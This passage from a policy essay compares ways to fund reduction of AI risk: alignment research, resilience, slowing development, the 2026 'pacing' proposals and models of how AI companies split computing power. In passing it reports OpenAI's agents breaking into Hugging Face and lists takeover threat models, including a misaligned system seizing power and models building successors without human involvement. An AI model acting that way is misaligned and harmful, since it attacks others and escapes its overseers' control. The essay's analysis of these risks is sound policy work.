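|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | Roughly $100–300 million a year at NASA recently | The share of large asteroids found, and where each is heading | A spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 |
| Pandemic preparedness | The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the world needed about $31 billion a year | How early an outbreak is noticed, how fast vaccines arrive | Vaccine trials and past epidemics |
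| AI safety research | Perhaps $2 billion a year from foundations and companies | How often models misbehave in tests | Success against failures with good tests, none yet measured against catastrophe |

The asteroid programme is a model of measurable protection, but its success so far doesn't mean that more spending would reduce the risk much further. An asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in half a million years, which is a chance of 20 in a million per decade. Astronomers have found more than 90% of these asteroids, and none of those is known to be on course to hit us in the next century. The chance that one of the rest will hit us is therefore less than 2 in a million per decade. The break-even test used earlier requires a $10 billion programme to lower the probability of extinction by about 3 in a million, so spending another $10 billion on large asteroids would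 fail the test even if it found every remaining one. Finding smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city, is a separate and better reason to continue the programme.

Pandemic preparedness probably has much more useful work left to fund, since epidemics are frequent and many countries lack basic laboratories. But measures of preparedness have misled people. The United States came first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' readiness for epidemics, and then had one of the highest Covid death rates among rich countries. The index measured capacities such as laboratories and plans better than it measured whether leaders would use them. Similarly, a government could have excellent AI evaluators and ignore their warnings.

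A funder who insists on evidence as strong as that for asteroid defense will give almost nothing to AI safety research, and perhaps miss the larger risk. But ignoring the difference in evidence leaves the funder with no protection against wishful thinking. A reasonable compromise is to use weights that allow for the chance that AI safety research achieves little, and to set aside some of the money for measuring what it achieves.

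### Making the models safe

Some people would put most of the money into research on the models themselves. Their best argument is that only a few companies build the most capable systems, so one good method can protect hundreds of millions of people as soon as those companies adopt it. Protecting the same people without changing the models means fixing thousands of programs and persuading every hospital to install the fixes.

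Outside defences may also fail against a system that is much more capable than the people it threatens. If they always fail, the risk in the layered example rises from 10% to 20%, and halving the chance of model failure lowers the risk by 10 percentage points instead of 5. Outside defences also increasingly rely on AI. A hospital that lets an AI system repair its software needs that system to be trustworthy, so alignment research can strengthen both layers.

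This argument is strong for systems that might escape human control but weaker for misuse, because anyone with a copy of an open model can remove its safeguards. If a criminal does that, the chance of "model failure" is 100% and the risk in the example is 50%, which only the defences can lower. Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for much of this safety research, which lowers the value of the next donated dollar.

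### Expecting some models to fail

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work even when inventions come quickly. They therefore expect people to have time to notice problems and adapt.

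Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the model is often the wrong place for a defence. If somebody asks a model for a polite email inviting customers to click on a link, the request can look the same whether it comes from a shop or a thief. An email provider can check who sent the message and where the link leads. They therefore favour resilience, which helps against many kinds of harm and doesn't require agreement about how dangerous AI will become. They worry that the alternative, keeping powerful AI in very few hands, would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those few making no mistakes.

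The email example is convincing, and the same reasoning applies to much ordinary crime. The hope that slow adoption will give people time is harder to sustain now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, because nobody had to adopt those agents for them to attack another company. The incident suggests that some dangers will arrive before most of the economy has changed at all. Resilience could still help, since better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, but it can be slow to build, as hospitals' long delays in installing patches show.

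Resilience deserves a large share of the money from a funder who is unsure which danger will come first. If the funder's main fear is an AI system that outwits its developers within a few years, resilience is useful as a backup but a poor substitute for prevention.

### Being able to stop

A third group would prioritize slowing AI development, or at least making a halt possible, because a test helps only if somebody acts on the result. Suppose a test detects 80% of dangerous systems, but there is only a 25% chance that anyone stops a system that fails it. The test then prevents 20% of dangerous releases. A perfect test would prevent 25%, while keeping the original test and raising the chance that someone stops a failed system to 50% would prevent 40%.

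Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that speed makes several dangers worse at once. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent people in every kind of mental work.) They describe five ways in which it could lead to catastrophe:

- A misaligned system takes power.
- Someone uses an obedient system to dominate everybody else.
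- A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- Rapid changes damage one institution after another until society collapses.
- People gradually hand over control to obedient systems because of competition.

Alignment research deals mainly with the first of these. If each of the five had an independent 2% chance of happening, the total risk would be about 9.6%. Solving alignment completely would lower it to 7.8%, while a slowdown that halved all five would lower it to 4.9%. The numbers are invented, and a slowdown might not help equally with all five, but the example shows why slower development appeals to people who worry about more than misalignment.

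Slowing AI development has serious drawbacks. *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post that extends one of Jones's earlier models, considers AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. A six-month pause for safety work lowers that annual risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most cases considered, the pause does more harm than good because people wait longer for the growth. The pause is worthwhile only if becoming richer continues to add a lot to people's wellbeing and either the future counts heavily or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. The author later reported an error in a separate calculation of how long a pause should last, so the six-month comparison is more reliable. It suggests that the value of a pause depends on the safety work people do during it.

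Restraining AI development could also delay alignment research, which depends partly on having advanced systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as a serious argument for speed, but it counts only against stopping before such systems exist, not against slowing down afterwards.

Competition is the main practical obstacle to slowing development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a game between two countries. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs overstate the value of winning, because the winner is exposed to most of the same catastrophes. If racing alone is worth less than 3, a country does best to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the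 same. Each country then needs a reliable way to check that the other is holding back, and a funder can help pay for that.

### The 2026 pacing proposals

"Pacing" has become the usual word for deliberately limiting how fast AI improves. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for pacing, but did not ask for a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many in the industry wanted a slowdown, but no company could risk slowing down alone.

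In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation. They include a 60- to 90-day wait meant to stop a model from building its own successor without human involvement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

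Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Critics doubt that companies should lead the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

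The most specific menu of options comes from a forecasting group, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggests that the US government could

- order a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers;
- require them to use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research;
- forbid them to use any model for AI research until nine months after its training ends;
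- set a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe that each company may create, with independent assessors to estimate it.

The 25% rule would address capability spillover by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, apart from approved exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be paying for work its competitors could use.

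The group most favours the risk ceiling, if governments can do it well, but its illustrative limit of 1% a month is very high. If three companies each create an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches about 40% in 17 months. The group admits that this risk is enormous by aviation standards, but thinks a company racing at full speed might create far more.

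These options could redirect much more money than foundations have. If a rule required AI companies to spend a quarter of their computing budgets on safety, Anthropic would have to spend about $4.5 billion a year at the rate of early 2026, over six times what it may now spend on computing for safety. A grant that raised the chance of such a rule by one percentage point would add about $38 million a year in expected safety research at Anthropic alone. American private foundations generally can't pay for lobbying, but they can fund studies of how to audit computing power and pay to train auditors.

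Other proposals try to limit what people would lose from restrictions on AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would apply restrictions only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Companies would then have a reason to move resources into spreading existing AI, making research automation safer or building resilience. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* would restrict large training runs aimed at AI that can automate AI research or create catastrophic weapons. Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and advance purchase promises to speed up AI that helps people forecast, negotiate and make policy. According to the note, somebody might still retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. But a funder could already pay for the helpful tools it lists, before any government has agreed to restrictions.

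Whether a country can slow down alone depends partly on how much its competitors copy it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. If so, slowing the leader also slows its followers. The article predicts that limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This makes national rules look more feasible than the idea of a two-country race suggests, though the estimate of the gap is uncertain and a long slowdown would be riskier than a short one.

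### Who gives up the computing power?

A company that does more safety research has to take computing power from somewhere. Gan, whose model of this choice came up earlier in connection with spending, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. His model covers the 18 months in which a company moves from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe in each month depends on

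$$\lambda=\bigl[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\bigr]\,e^{-S}$$

$F$ is the AI's capability, and $\dot F$ is how fast it is improving. $h$ is the danger from having a system that capable for a month, and $k$ is the danger from each step up in capability. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to it halves all later danger. Half of the learning happens without any computing power reserved for safety. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power reserved for safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.

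If the company takes the computing power from customers, they get worse service during the 18 months, but each new capability arrives on time. If it takes the computing power from capability research, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new capability, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level and customers wait longer for the finished system.

Which source is better depends on how much customers would gain from that finished system. When capability research ends, it frees a lot of computing power. Gan finds that if customers could then use more than 63.5% of the company's total, they would lose more from a delay than from giving up computing power now. Below 63.5%, they would lose less if capability research slowed. He considers one case in which customers can use 95% and another in which they can use 45%, so the better source differs between the two.

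The 63.5% applies to his baseline, in which customers lose about two months' worth of service, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. If extra computing power quickly becomes less valuable to customers, the threshold rises to 240%, so capability research should always give way. If its value falls more slowly, the threshold drops to 43%. Capability research should also give way whenever it uses more than about 64% of the computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the extra computing power should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for research could be below 64%.

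The fall in the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% comes from the version in which customers bear the loss from extra safety work. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to a constant 14.8% lowers the probability to about 58%. For the same total loss to customers, the company can lower it to 51% by starting with more than a third of its computing power on safety and cutting that share to 5% by the time the AI is halfway to its final capability. Starting high helps because early knowledge reduces the danger in all the later months, and because customers lose less while the company has less computing power and weaker models to offer them.

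The starting figure of 75% comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would lower the probability to 40%, a figure adapted from the same illustration. The working paper models one regulated company and represents its rivals only by a deadline. Nobody has fitted the model to data on real safety research, so the fall to 51% follows largely from assuming that safety research works well. The comparison between early and late spending is more useful to a funder because it doesn't depend on the starting probability.

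### Spending now or later

A foundation also has to choose between giving now and investing the money to give later. Suppose it invests $100 million for a year and earns 5%. If the field's spending doubles in that year and returns are logarithmic, each dollar will then remove half as much risk, so the $105 million will do about as much good as $52 million would today. Foundations are increasing their AI budgets quickly, which is a strong reason to give early.

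The best reason to wait is that safety research may become more productive once researchers have better AI to study and use. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would prefer to gain time late, and it criticises fixed shares of computing power because most of the time they gain comes early. Gan's baseline instead assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive throughout. In his model, putting relatively more into safety later could be better only if productivity rose more than threefold over the 18 months. A larger rise is quite possible, given how cheaply AI agents already search for training methods that fix known failures.

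The answer therefore depends on the kind of spending. Researchers and inspectors take years to train, and factories can't make enough respirators for a country in a week, so a funder should pay for these early. Computing time and AI agents are quick to buy and may soon do much more per dollar, so a funder could reasonably hold back some money for them, provided it decides in advance when to spend it.
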